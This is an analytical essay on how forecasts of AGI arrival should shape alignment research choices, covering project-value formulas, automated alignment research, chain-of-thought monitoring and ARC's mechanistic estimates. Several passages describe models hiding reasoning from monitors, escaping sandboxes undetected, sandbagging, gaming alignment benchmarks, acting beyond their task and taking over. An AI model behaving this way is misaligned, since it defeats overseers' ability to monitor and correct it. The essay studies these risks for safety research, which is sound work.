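Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from a few colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median estimate was that AI was only 0.22 times as likely to arrive within twenty years as in the fifty years after that. But they expected the later scenario to receive ten times as much work, and thought present research was 1.5 times as relevant to the earlier one. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.3, so extra work on the earlier scenario was about three times as valuable, despite being much less likely to be needed.

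The result reverses in a second model, where research attracts more research. If a 1% increase in the work done so far leads to 1% more work at every later date, the expected benefit no longer depends on when the deadline falls. The sooner problem then has an advantage only if people have neglected it so far. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work, which makes work on the sooner problem 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as valuable as work on the later one.

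The estimates varied so much that these results are only suggestive. Combining the lowest answers to each question in the first model gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives about 150. Still, the probabilities have clearly changed since 2015. With the other medians unchanged, work on the sooner problem is more valuable in both models if AI by 2035 is at least a third as likely as AI in the following fifty years. Ord's current forecast probably meets that condition easily.

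The model also depends on logarithmic returns, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledges. Suppose a problem definitely needs 1,000 researcher-years and nothing short of that helps. If there is time for only 300 before 2027, one more researcher-year achieves nothing, however few people are working on it.

### A formula for comparing projects

These considerations fit into one formula. The value of a project is the sum, over every possible date *t*, of

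P(*t*) × R(*t*) × E(*t*) × C(*t*).

P is the probability that AGI arrives at that date. R is the chance that the work is ready before developers train that system, and E is how much good the work does if it is ready in time. C is the project's counterfactual share, the part of the benefit that nobody else would have supplied.

In an invented example, there are three possible deadlines and two projects that could start now. Project A takes six months and is designed for today's models, so it becomes less useful as systems change. Project B takes three years and would do much more good, but it can't be ready by 2027. The table combines readiness and effect into one number.

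| | AGI in 2027 | AGI in 2032 | AGI in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Effect of A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Effect of B | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Share that others would not have supplied | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

If we ignore what other people do, A scores 0.58 (0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1) and B scores 2.4 (0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 4). B looks about four times as good, even though it has a 40% chance of achieving nothing.

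The last row changes the answer because it accounts for work that others will do anyway. If AGI comes in 2032, others will by then have supplied three quarters of what either project offers, and by 2045 nearly all of it. B's score falls to 0.36, but A's falls only to 0.44, because most of A's value was in the 2027 case, where nobody else has time to do the work.

The counterfactual shares affect this choice at least as much as the dates do. If the remaining probability is split evenly between the other two dates, A is the better project without the shares only if 2027 is more than 79% likely, and including the shares lowers that threshold to about 35%. Two people who agree on how likely each date is could therefore still choose different projects because they disagree about what everyone else will be doing.

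The shares are very hard to estimate. If others would supply two thirds of the benefit by 2032 instead of three quarters, B comes out slightly ahead. Giving both projects the same shares is also unrealistic. An unfashionable project that no company would pay for keeps a large share of its benefit for decades, while a popular one might lose most of its share within months.

B's unfinished results may also be worth something. If they did 0.2 units of good in the 2027 case, they would add 0.08 to B's score and bring it level with A at 0.44. A team that chooses a slow project can therefore raise the project's expected value by arranging the work so that the early stages are useful on their own.

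### Lead time and the order of projects

The table assumes that A would certainly be ready for a system that arrives in 2027. But if A starts in December 2026, it finishes in June 2027. If a developer then needs six months before it can use the result, A would be ready only at the end of the year, and a system that arrives in 2027 must start training before then. If A has only a 50% chance of being ready in time, its score drops to 0.24. B is the better project unless that chance is at least about 80%.

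Lead time therefore most reduces the value of projects that depend on the nearest date. In this example, a three-year project aimed at 2032 could wait another year for adoption without losing any value. For a 2027 deadline, the safer choice is a method that a company can add to a finished model.

The same team might also do both projects. If it does A first, B finishes in June 2030, still in time for 2032, and the two together score 0.80. In the opposite order they score only 0.40, because A finishes too late for the case where it matters most. Delaney argues more generally in *What timelines to act on* that switching from short projects to long ones is easier than the reverse, because if AGI turns out to be far off, there is time to make a new plan.

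This advantage is smaller in practice than in the example. There, B loses nothing by starting six months late because AGI never arrives between 2028 and 2031. With a smooth spread of dates, every delay reduces a slow project's value. Delaney notes that some slow work, such as building a research community, can't be rushed at the end.

### Work that takes a fixed number of years

How much a late start harms alignment research depends on how much of the work people can do in parallel. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes an extreme case in *a note about differential technological development*. Suppose aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that people work on in parallel, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish, however many people join in. If AGI is 26 years away,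 anything that brings AGI two years closer makes success impossible, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of parallel work.

Soares thinks that studying how models behave is mostly parallel work, while developing the right concepts for understanding minds is mostly serial. Commenters replied that engineering goes much faster when more people join, as in wartime, and that a practical craft of alignment might be enough without a complete theory. Ord was much less sure that serial depth mattered, and the examples he knew from business research involved delays of a couple of years at most.

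If the longest chain takes two years, researchers who start today could finish before most of the forecast dates. If it takes 25, they would finish too late even for the 2045 forecast, and only a delay to AGI or a faster way of doing the research would help.

AI might speed up this research, but adding workers doesn't remove the need to do some steps in order. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers the same limit in AI research. A hard limit on parallel work would prevent explosive growth even after automation, though AI systems could also speed up research in other ways, such as by becoming more intelligent.

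Better tools can also be a reason to wait. *Postponing research can sometimes be the optimal decision* argues that starting a project now is inefficient if a coming tool would let people finish it before anyone needs the results. Suppose a tool will arrive in two years and cut a five-year project to one year. If nobody needs the answer for at least three years, people can wait for the tool and still finish on time.

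Nobody knows when people will need an alignment result. Waiting for an AI tool that can do the research fails if AGI comes within three years or if the tool is late. The argument for waiting applies best to work that AI is already learning to do. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) expected AI to take over well-specified technical work first and people to keep the job of turning vague worries into precise questions for longer.

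### Whether unequal costs favour the near date

Some people argue for acting as if AGI is near even if it probably isn't. In an April 2026 RAND review, Sarma and colleagues discuss a common version of this argument, which holds that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. If powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, developers could release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, the people who prepared too early will still have built up useful expertise and ways to test AI.

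In a simple form of the argument, preparing too early costs *a* and being caught unprepared costs *b*. Preparing for the near date is then the better choice when its probability is greater than

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

If being unprepared is nine times as costly, a 10% chance of an early date is enough.

The review also gives the case against this. Money and attention spent on an unlikely emergency can't go to present problems. Hasty regulation can favour large companies over small ones and discourage research without anyone ever knowing what was lost. These harms are easy to overlook because they build up slowly and fall on many people, whereas a disaster is vivid. Taken to an extreme, the argument would also justify almost any spending on safety, because the threshold is practically zero if *b* is the end of civilisation.

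The argument has a more basic flaw when used to choose between research projects. It weighs the harm of a catastrophe against wasted effort, but losing control of AGI in 2045 would be about as bad as in 2027. A project's value depends on how much it reduces the chance of losing control. If a project would lower that risk by 0.1 percentage points in the 2027 case and by a full point in the 2045 case, the severity of the catastrophe is no reason to favour the 2027 case.

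The near date could still deserve extra weight for other reasons, and the formula already includes the best of them. If AGI arrives early, fewer people will have worked on the problem, present research is more likely to fit the system that arrives, and the danger may be greater because there was less time to prepare. Delaney observes that this last reason depends on how dangerous one thinks AGI is overall. If catastrophe is unlikely, most of the risk probably comes from unusually early dates, so work aimed at them can do the most good. But if catastrophe is nearly certain without a long period of preparation, there may be a good chance of avoiding it only when AGI arrives later. Delaney finds the reasons for the near date somewhat stronger and suggests planning around the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will have arrived.

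The newsletter Multiplier shows how much such adjustments can matter. It starts from Ryan Greenblatt's rough view that 15% of the importance of decisions about AI falls before 2029. It then assumes that, compared with work between 2029 and 2036, earlier work is three times as effective and later work a third as effective. This raises the share of importance before 2029 to 44%. In the newsletter's example, a master's degree that delays someone's career by two years is worth taking without the adjustment but not with it. However, the threefold factor came from a loosely related internal survey and, according to the newsletter, could be completely wrong.

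Preventing an AI takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is good. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) estimates how good that future would be if AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, who wrote the paper, both thought it would be best in the 2035 case. They expected more time to prevent a small group from seizing power than in the 2027 case, and less chance of an authoritarian government leading in AI than in the 2045 case.

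Forethought estimates that success is worth about 30 to 50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case. A one-percentage-point reduction in risk in the 2035 case would therefore be worth as much as a reduction of up to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Forethought thinks that well-informed researchers who can start immediately may achieve that larger reduction, but that funders should aim closer to 2035 because money takes longer to use well.

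If the 2035 figures are used for 2032, project A scores slightly higher than B on Taylor's estimates (0.45 to 0.43), and B scores higher on MacAskill's (0.52 to 0.46). Taylor and MacAskill both say they could easily have ranked the dates differently on another day. When the scores are this close, it makes more sense to choose the project the team would do well than to rely on a difference of a few hundredths.

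### What is lost if the date proves late

The largest loss from planning only for 2027 would be slow projects that never get started. Ord recalls hesitating to write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. Many people who work on such risks have since told him that the book inspired them. He now estimates that a new book would take about five years to have a real effect, and he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner. A book would therefore keep about 80% of the value it would have without a deadline.

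Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's dates would subtract much more from the value of a long project. In an August 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord says that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value and still be the right choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative. That is true, but such large advantages are probably rare, and successful books are easier to remember than failed projects. Ord also acknowledges that direct work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which can matter more than the chance of finishing too late.

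Field-building suffers most from repeated postponement. Forethought puts the past growth of effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, at roughly 10 to 25% a year. At those rates, the movement's resources would grow two- to sixfold in eight years. If people stop recruiting and training each time a deadline seems close, they lose some of that growth, and the loss compounds.

Funding growth isn't guaranteed either. The movement's funding had grown by an estimated 37% a year between 2015 and 2021 when the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* said funders should probably be spending more immediately. One of the two funders the paper named was the FTX Foundation, whose money disappeared when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

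A missed date also damages credibility. Cotton-Barratt warned in 2015 that if work preparing for early AI grew large and people took it as a confident prediction that AI was coming soon, it could look silly later and make it harder to get attention for the more likely case, in which AI arrives later. Ord expects some of this damage in 2027, because so many people have heard the *AI 2027* scenario described as a firm prediction. Researchers can limit the damage by stating probabilities and explaining why a 20% chance is worth preparing for.

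Work aimed at the near date may also be poorly suited to the world if AGI arrives later. Ord points out that by 2035 other companies or countries could be leading AI, and the public might support regulation that seems impossible today. A researcher who had spent years learning one company's systems and winning over its managers would then benefit much less from that work. Ord also thinks people who expect a late date should be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in charge now.

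Fear of regret is a poor guide to choosing between long projects and preparation for early AI, because a project can turn out badly and still have been the best choice given what people knew at the time. Ord worries that people avoid long projects because they would feel foolish if AI made the work obsolete just before they finished. Cotton-Barratt had the opposite worry, that people would avoid preparing for early AI because they would probably look back on it as a waste of time.

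Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding in advance what evidence would change a plan. For example, long-timeline assumptions would need revision if AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automated more than half of AI research. In March, Redwood Research put AI's time horizon for easily checked programming tasks at a month or more, so AI may have met the first condition for some kinds of software before the review came out. The second condition is harder to judge from outside.

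Governments and research funders can also support projects that prepare for several possible AGI arrival dates at once, which an individual usually can't do well. Ord recommends that people specialise, with somebody preparing for each plausible date. Delaney would have staff at AI companies concentrate on very early dates and high-school students on later ones, even if they all share the same forecast.

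Diminishing returns support this division. If enough teams choose projects like A, others would supply a fifth of A's benefit even in the 2027 case. A's score would then fall to 0.36, the same as B's, so the next team would lose nothing by choosing B. Ord suspects that people working on AI safety may have gone beyond hedging against an early date and started betting on it, but he isn't sure, because the full range of work under way is hard to know.

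## Research on today's systems, and handing research to AI

Researchers who prepare for the earliest AGI dates mostly study the models that exist now. If AGI is two or three generations away, developers will probably build it much as they built their latest model, and a safety method that doesn't fit their current training process will come too late. Many of these researchers don't expect people to finish the work, and hope instead to align an AI that is good enough to do alignment research and can then help align its successors.

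### Planning as if AGI were about to arrive

Since at least 2023, alignment researchers have tested their priorities by imagining a company that is close to building AGI, with rivals not far behind. A rival may release a more dangerous system if the company leaves its own unused, but the company's system may seize power if it is used for everything. The researchers then try to work out what the company should do using methods it could have ready within months.

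By default, the company would probably pretrain a model on text and then reward it for answers that reviewers like. That could go wrong even if every answer looked good. The model might predict consequences of its answers that the reviewers don't foresee, and training would then reward it for misleading them. Or it might behave well only until it had real power. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, calls this second possibility the King Lear problem, after the king who hands his kingdom to the daughters who flatter him.

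The company already has the tools for the obvious remedies. Reviewers can use other AI systems to help find faults in an answer. Testers can stage situations in which the model appears to have a chance to seize power, and see whether it tries. Either remedy could fail, because the reviewers and their AI helpers may still lack knowledge that the model has, or the model may detect that the situation is staged.

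The imagined company has so little time that research that takes a year or two to produce results has no value in the exercise. The exercise is therefore useful for finding gaps in the preparations for 2027, but it is a poor way to compare those preparations with slower work.

### Google DeepMind's approach

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (April 2025) set out how Google DeepMind intended to prepare for AI that performs at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They acknowledged that some other methods might give firmer theoretical guarantees, but said it was unclear whether those methods would be ready in time. They chose rougher methods that researchers could test on existing models, and justified this choice with four assumptions.

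| Assumption | Consequence for the research |
|---|---|
| Present methods, broadly understood, can take AI past human ability. | People can't oversee such a system alone, so AI has to help. |
| Powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. | Developers need safety measures that they can add to existing training quickly. |
| AI could speed up its own development. | People may have very little time to react, so AI may have to do some of the safety work. |
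| Abilities grow without large jumps as computing power and research effort grow. | Researchers can test their methods on each new model and plan only for the next few steps in scale. |

Shah and colleagues call the resulting approach "anytime", because a company should be able to put the measures in place at short notice. It has two lines of defence. Developers first try to train an aligned model, using AI to help people judge its behaviour. In case that fails, they also treat the finished model as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. The team warns against training a model on its monitor's output, because the model might learn to hide bad behaviour.

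Events since then have mostly strengthened the assumptions. AI has solved mathematical problems that experts could not, and METR's findings make it more plausible that AI is speeding up its own development. The assumption about jumps is the most doubtful, because a single ability can rise sharply from one model to the next, as performance on freelance work did with Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the chance that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its safety argument. Anthropic's faster pace doesn't contradict the assumption, which allows progress of any speed in calendar time.

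The approach also leaves some problems for later, including the new risks that superintelligence would bring. That was a reasonable choice for a team that expected several more generations of models first. If automated research moves as fast as the AI Futures Project expects, those problems could need attention a few months after the first Superhuman AI Researcher, and AI would have to do much of the remaining work.

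### How AI could take over alignment research

OpenAI's Superalignment team planned in 2023 to hand most of the alignment problem to an automated researcher. The team no longer exists, but the company has kept the idea. Fortune reported in September 2026 that OpenAI said it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a system that could choose its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. Pachocki describes the plan as building such a system, "iterating with it on the alignment problem", and finding ways to keep people involved as AI improves itself.

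The plan needs a first AI researcher trustworthy enough to use. Building one is probably easier than aligning AGI in the abstract, because if AGI is near, that researcher will closely resemble models that people can already experiment on. Today's models mostly try to do what users ask. Their common faults, such as flattering the user, are fairly mild, and a company can tolerate some of them if it can catch serious faults.

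Pachocki describes two methods for training good behaviour, both with known weaknesses. The first is to reward a model during reinforcement learning for following written principles, usually with another AI as the judge. This works well on average but can fail in situations the training didn't cover. In an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions well outside their task. The second method is to build on examples of good behaviour in the pretraining data. If developers then train the model hard enough on difficult goals, it can learn to use good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

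Both methods have improved. Pachocki writes that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes some of the improvement to work that took a long time to produce results. He also warns that alignment may not improve fast enough to keep ahead of general ability.

Next, the AI has to do research that people can check. In August 2026, Anthropic tested whether AI agents could carry out alignment training themselves, which is a fairly easy case. The agents tried to reduce faults such as deception, flattery and giving in to "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's safety training). Anthropic chose these faults partly because public benchmarks already exist for many of them, so an agent can try a change, measure the result and try again. It contrasted them with problems that are much harder to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows.

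Even in the easy case, an automated researcher whose only goal is a better score might find training that teaches the model to game the benchmark before it finds a real improvement. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when a company reports good scores on alignment benchmarks, outsiders find it hard to tell whether this has happened. Someone would have to test the model in ways that the automated researcher had not seen.

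Finally, each model has to help align the next. The argument works like a proof by induction. If the first AI researcher is aligned, and every AI researcher can both build a more capable successor and align it, then the whole chain is aligned, and people never have to align a superintelligence themselves. In this version of the plan, work on today's models is direct progress toward aligning the first AI researcher.

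The repeated step is harder to defend than the first one. A company can usually tell that a new model is more capable because it does things the old one couldn't, but to tell that the model is aligned, the company has to distinguish good behaviour from a convincing imitation, which gets harder as the model gets smarter. At some point in the chain, a model may be able to build its successor but not align it. The successor would still score well on tests and make money, so there might be no obvious sign of a problem.

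Giving alignment a larger share of the computing power doesn't solve this. Suppose an AI produces 100 alignment results, 20 of them flawed, and reviewers accept 90% of the sound ones. If they also accept 10% of the flawed ones, about 3% of the accepted results are flawed (2 out of 74). If the flaws are so subtle that reviewers accept 90% of the flawed results too, 20% of the accepted results are flawed, the same as before the review. Producing a hundred times as many results would leave both percentages unchanged.

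More computing power might help if researchers demanded something stricter than alignment but easier to check, such as a mathematical proof that a system will stay within certain limits. Such a proof would take far more effort than an informal argument, but automation makes that effort easier to supply. Nobody yet knows of a property that is both strict enough to guarantee alignment and practical to prove for a large neural network. People would still have to decide whether the theorem covered the danger they were worried about.

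### How errors could pass from one model to the next

An AI doing research can pass on a flaw unintentionally. If it writes training examples for the next model or judges that model's answers, the next model learns its blind spots. It can also make an honest mistake, as Astra did when it misread its own pilot experiment, and other agents may then base a training method on the result.

A misaligned AI researcher could do the same damage on purpose, for example by weakening a safety test or choosing its successor's aims. Even a model that behaves well in a single conversation may, if it has notes and long-term memory, reason its way to different aims over months of work. Other agents may then pick up those aims from its notes.

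Small risks also add up over repeated handovers. If each handover has an independent probability *q* of going well, the chance that all *n* go well is *q*^*n*. For ten handovers, that is about 60% if *q* is 95% and about 90% if *q* is 99%. Ten handovers would take roughly three to five years with a new model every four to six months, but less than a year if faster AI research produced a new model every month.

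Real handovers wouldn't be independent of one another. A later model might find and repair an earlier mistake, which would improve the odds, and the company could go back to an older model it trusted. But an inherited flaw could make the next flaw harder to notice, particularly if models from the same family do the research, the reviewing and the monitoring.

A commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 calls Pachocki's plan circular. Pachocki admits that people can't fully understand these systems and that monitoring is becoming less reliable, but proposes to solve the problem with another system that people can't fully understand. The commentary grants that scientists have often used tools before they understood them.

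The objection is strongest for research that people can judge only by trusting the AI that did it. A computer-checked proof or a repeatable experiment doesn't depend much on its author's motives. *Risk Report* shows the difference, because it includes Claude's review of Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk. If Claude finds a mistake in the assessment, people can confirm the mistake themselves. Claude's approval is much weaker evidence, because the assessment is about models like Claude.

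Pachocki would probably reply that people need AI's help. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of how training generalises to new situations, and he thinks they are unlikely to develop one soon without more powerful AI. He may be right that the plan is necessary, but it could still fail.

### Whether findings on present models carry over

Research on today's models is less useful if AGI turns out to be a different kind of system. In December 2023, Thane Ruthenis made an extreme version of this argument in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*. The classic fears about AI concern systems that, like people, can form goals, work out how to achieve them and plot in secret. Optimists had pointed out that language models showed no sign of this. Ruthenis agreed, but took it as evidence that language models were not on the way to AGI, rather than that AGI would be safe.

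Ruthenis argued that language models were both safe and limited in ability because they lacked hidden, goal-directed planning. A developer who removed the limit would therefore also remove the safety, possibly without noticing. Ruthenis imagined a team with good evidence that its models are safe. The team makes what looks like a small change to their design and keeps relying on the old evidence while training a model that can scheme.

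A commenter replied that "nearly no data" was an overstatement. The commenter said that the good behaviour of ordinary chatbots may be weak evidence about more powerful systems, but that researchers can learn more by deliberately giving a model a dangerous flaw and studying it. The commenter also argued that AI no smarter than people could automate research if it were fast and cheap, so people might only need to align a system at that level. Ruthenis conceded that the title might not have been the most accurate but mostly stood by it.

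Many people who expect AGI soon would reject Ruthenis's starting point. They would argue that if AGI is only slightly more capable than the current Claude, it will probably be about as well aligned. That prediction would be badly wrong only if the model became dangerous at almost the same moment as it became able to automate research. This could happen, but nobody has given a strong reason to expect it. The argument assumes that AGI is near and similar to present models, so it does not apply if AGI needs several breakthroughs first.

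Events since 2023 have weakened Ruthenis's prediction that language models would not produce outstanding scientific discoveries. In 2026 they solved famous problems in mathematics, though Ruthenis could answer that they have not yet founded a new field. These results also make another part of the argument more worrying, because if limited ability and safety have the same cause, models that exceed the expected limits are also less likely to be safe.

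In either case, experiments on the models of 2026 are more relevant to AGI than experiments on the chatbots of 2023, because the newer models work for hours as agents and carry out parts of AI research. Some methods could not have existed earlier. Pachocki notes that progress in alignment has usually come with progress in AI generally. His example is chain-of-thought monitoring, which became possible only when models began to write out their reasoning.

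How well a finding carries over to later systems also depends on what it is about. A map of how one network represents deception may be useless for a network with a different design. Restrictions on file access work for almost any agent, at least until it is capable enough to get around them.

### The decline of chain-of-thought monitoring

Chain-of-thought monitoring shows how quickly a method that depends on a feature of current models can lose value. It worked because OpenAI chose to reward its reasoning models for good results but tried not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so training gave a model no direct incentive to keep a bad plan out of its written reasoning. The company even hid the reasoning from users of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to avoid later pressure to make the text presentable.

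*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) recommended investing in monitoring models' written reasoning but warned that this method could be fragile. Fourteen months later, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise. Models have also become better at controlling their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing it out.

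The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests models before release, published similar findings on December 2. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI expected when it warned of the problem in May.

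One of the tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a student with strong competition skills about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model in the test solved only problems that would take about six. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and solving a mathematics problem silently is not the same as plotting silently. But the result weakens the hope, raised by several people in reply to Ruthenis, that AI might be able to automate research while still having to write down any complicated plan. The commenter who objected to Ruthenis's title gave that outcome a probability of about 15% in 2023, and others thought it much more likely.

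AISI also told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. In another test, researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what an agent can do. Recent models escaped the weakest sandboxes more often than older ones without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions, but the monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The models were following instructions in both tests, so the results show what they can do rather than how often they would do it unprompted.

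AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) cites recent incidents, including one during the institute's own testing, in which agents did not behave as their developers intended. Pachocki hopes to restore some of the lost visibility by studying what makes reasoning readable and by training monitors that examine a network's internal activity directly. If those monitors work, they will detect some of the reasoning that a model does not write down. They will need testing on each new generation of models, since internal activity may change with a model's design.

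An alignment method that works for only a few model generations can still be worth developing. If AGI is two generations away, chain-of-thought monitoring needs to work for only two more generations, and even a partial view of a model's reasoning could expose a serious problem. If AGI is ten generations away, the main benefit of monitoring may be what researchers learn while it works. Paul Christiano makes a similar distinction in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He expects better grading of models' work to help for the next few generations, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

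### METR's review of the present risk

Anthropic argued in its August *Risk Report* that catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was unlikely, partly because its experience with earlier models made severe hidden misalignment in the current ones improbable. This reasoning again assumes that what is learned from one generation of models carries over to the next.

METR reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and only to a lesser extent because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing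 examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. Deeper access might have changed METR's view in either direction. Cotra, writing for herself rather than METR, thinks the whole field has this problem because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control.

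If METR is right, current models are fairly safe mainly because their abilities are limited, and developers are working hard to remove those limits. A Superhuman AI Researcher, which the AI Futures Project expects in 2027, would by definition lack most of them. Alignment training and monitoring would then have to provide the protection that limited ability provides now.

The same limits make present models poor alignment researchers. Handing over the research works best if there is a period when AI has good enough judgement to make real progress on alignment but can't yet do serious harm or deceive the people checking it. Nobody knows whether such a period will come or how long it would last. Better monitoring and tighter access controls could lengthen it, because they let a company safely use a more capable AI than it otherwise could.

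## Whether slow, foundational research is still worth starting

If AI becomes dangerous before it becomes good at alignment research, people will need methods that nobody has invented yet. Some researchers are therefore starting projects that could take years, even though they think AGI may be a year or two away. Paul Christiano, for example, returned in 2026 to run the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment, despite thinking that AI could take over within a year.

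### Christiano's argument for a backup plan

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives a 20 to 30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. By "break down" he means that a company could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over.

Most current research tries to shape how models generalise from their training, to stop them from doing harm, or to detect misalignment. These approaches could all fail at about the same time. Any sufficiently capable model might learn to do whatever training is most likely to reward, however developers adjust the details. Monitoring would stop working once people couldn't tell whether another AI's warnings of malicious behaviour were real or false. A company might also detect a misaligned model and have no way to fix it.

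Governments and companies could then slow down, but Christiano expects a delay of months or years rather than decades. He thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of danger. He also expects the delay to be chaotic, with immediate threats taking most of people's attention. AI might still be bad at conceptual research, and people might take too long to understand and trust any good ideas it produced.

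Suppose existing alignment methods fail in two years and governments then delay more powerful AI by eighteen months. A group that starts now would have three and a half years to find an alternative, while one that waits for the failure would have only eighteen months, in the middle of a crisis.

Waiting would make more sense if seeing the failure were likely to help researchers find a solution. Christiano doubts it would. He thinks a model that hacks into Hugging Face for reward and a model that tries to take over the US government differ mainly in capability, so researchers can already study the problem. He may be too confident, since new kinds of model have sometimes made new safety methods possible, such as chain-of-thought monitoring.

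Christiano thinks the large majority of alignment work should go into understanding how AI systems behave, with a little effort on fundamentally new methods like ARC's. He gives ARC roughly a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its staff's work obsolete. Including smaller benefits, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. Outsiders may want to lower that estimate because he is judging his own organisation, but even half that reduction would be a lot for a small group.

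### How ARC's plan would work

Researchers can measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves random mathematics problems by giving it a few thousand and counting the correct answers, but nobody can work out that rate from the model's weights. ARC wants to calculate such rates from how the weights transform the inputs, without running the model and observing its answers. It calls a rate calculated this way a mechanistic estimate.

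Such estimates would help most with rare failures. If a model behaves catastrophically on a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in *N* independent tests is

(1 − *p*)^*N*.

A model that fails once in a million uses has about a 90% chance of passing 100,000 tests without a failure, yet it would fail about a thousand times in a billion uses. Tests are even less informative if the model can recognise them. AIcrowd, which organised a 2026 contest with ARC on estimating a network's behaviour from its weights, points out that a sufficiently capable system is unlikely to fall for traps.

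The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by Michael Winer, describes ARC's plan. While a developer trains a model, ARC's tools would detect structure as it forms in the weights and turn it into "advice" for a program that makes mechanistic estimates. The program would also need a description of the inputs the model will receive. It would estimate the probability that the model causes a catastrophe, and the developer would train the model to lower that probability.

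Ordinary training scores only what a model does on the inputs it receives, so a deceptive model that behaves perfectly on those inputs gets the same score as an honest one. ARC's training objective would also depend on what the model would do in situations that developers can't stage, which could give the two models different scores.

Christiano gives the example of a chess program that sometimes loses on purpose. In those games, the estimate ARC's method produces of the program's chance of winning would fall, though the output would never state that the program wasn't trying, and the explanation of the program would be far too complicated for a person to read. A company could similarly use the method to estimate the chance that an investigation of an incident would find something badly wrong. That estimate should rise sharply if a model had started trying to take over. This wouldn't catch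 a takeover that no investigation could detect, and Christiano has only a partial idea of how to handle that case.

ARC wants to watch training because the finished weights may reveal too little. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If a model's weights ended up like that, analysing them after training could be hopeless.

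The plan rests on two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation. If simulated billiard balls keep gathering on one side of the table, for instance, someone can eventually work out why. Christiano thinks this is very likely true. The second is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour. Mathematicians have discovered thousands of patterns by hand and usually explained them by hand. Developers find much more complicated behaviours through automatic training, and ARC hopes a similar automatic search can find the explanations. Christiano gives this less than an even chance.

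### What ARC has achieved

ARC's clearest result is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the average output of simple networks with random weights. The method describes how the numbers in each layer are distributed, starting with their averages and how they vary together. More detailed versions add cumulants, which measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The method calculates each layer's description from the previous layer's, without running any inputs through the network.

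If a layer has *n* units and the typical error must be no more than *ε*, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/*ε*². The team proved that their method takes time proportional to *n*/*ε*² for networks of fixed depth and small enough *ε*. In experiments on networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

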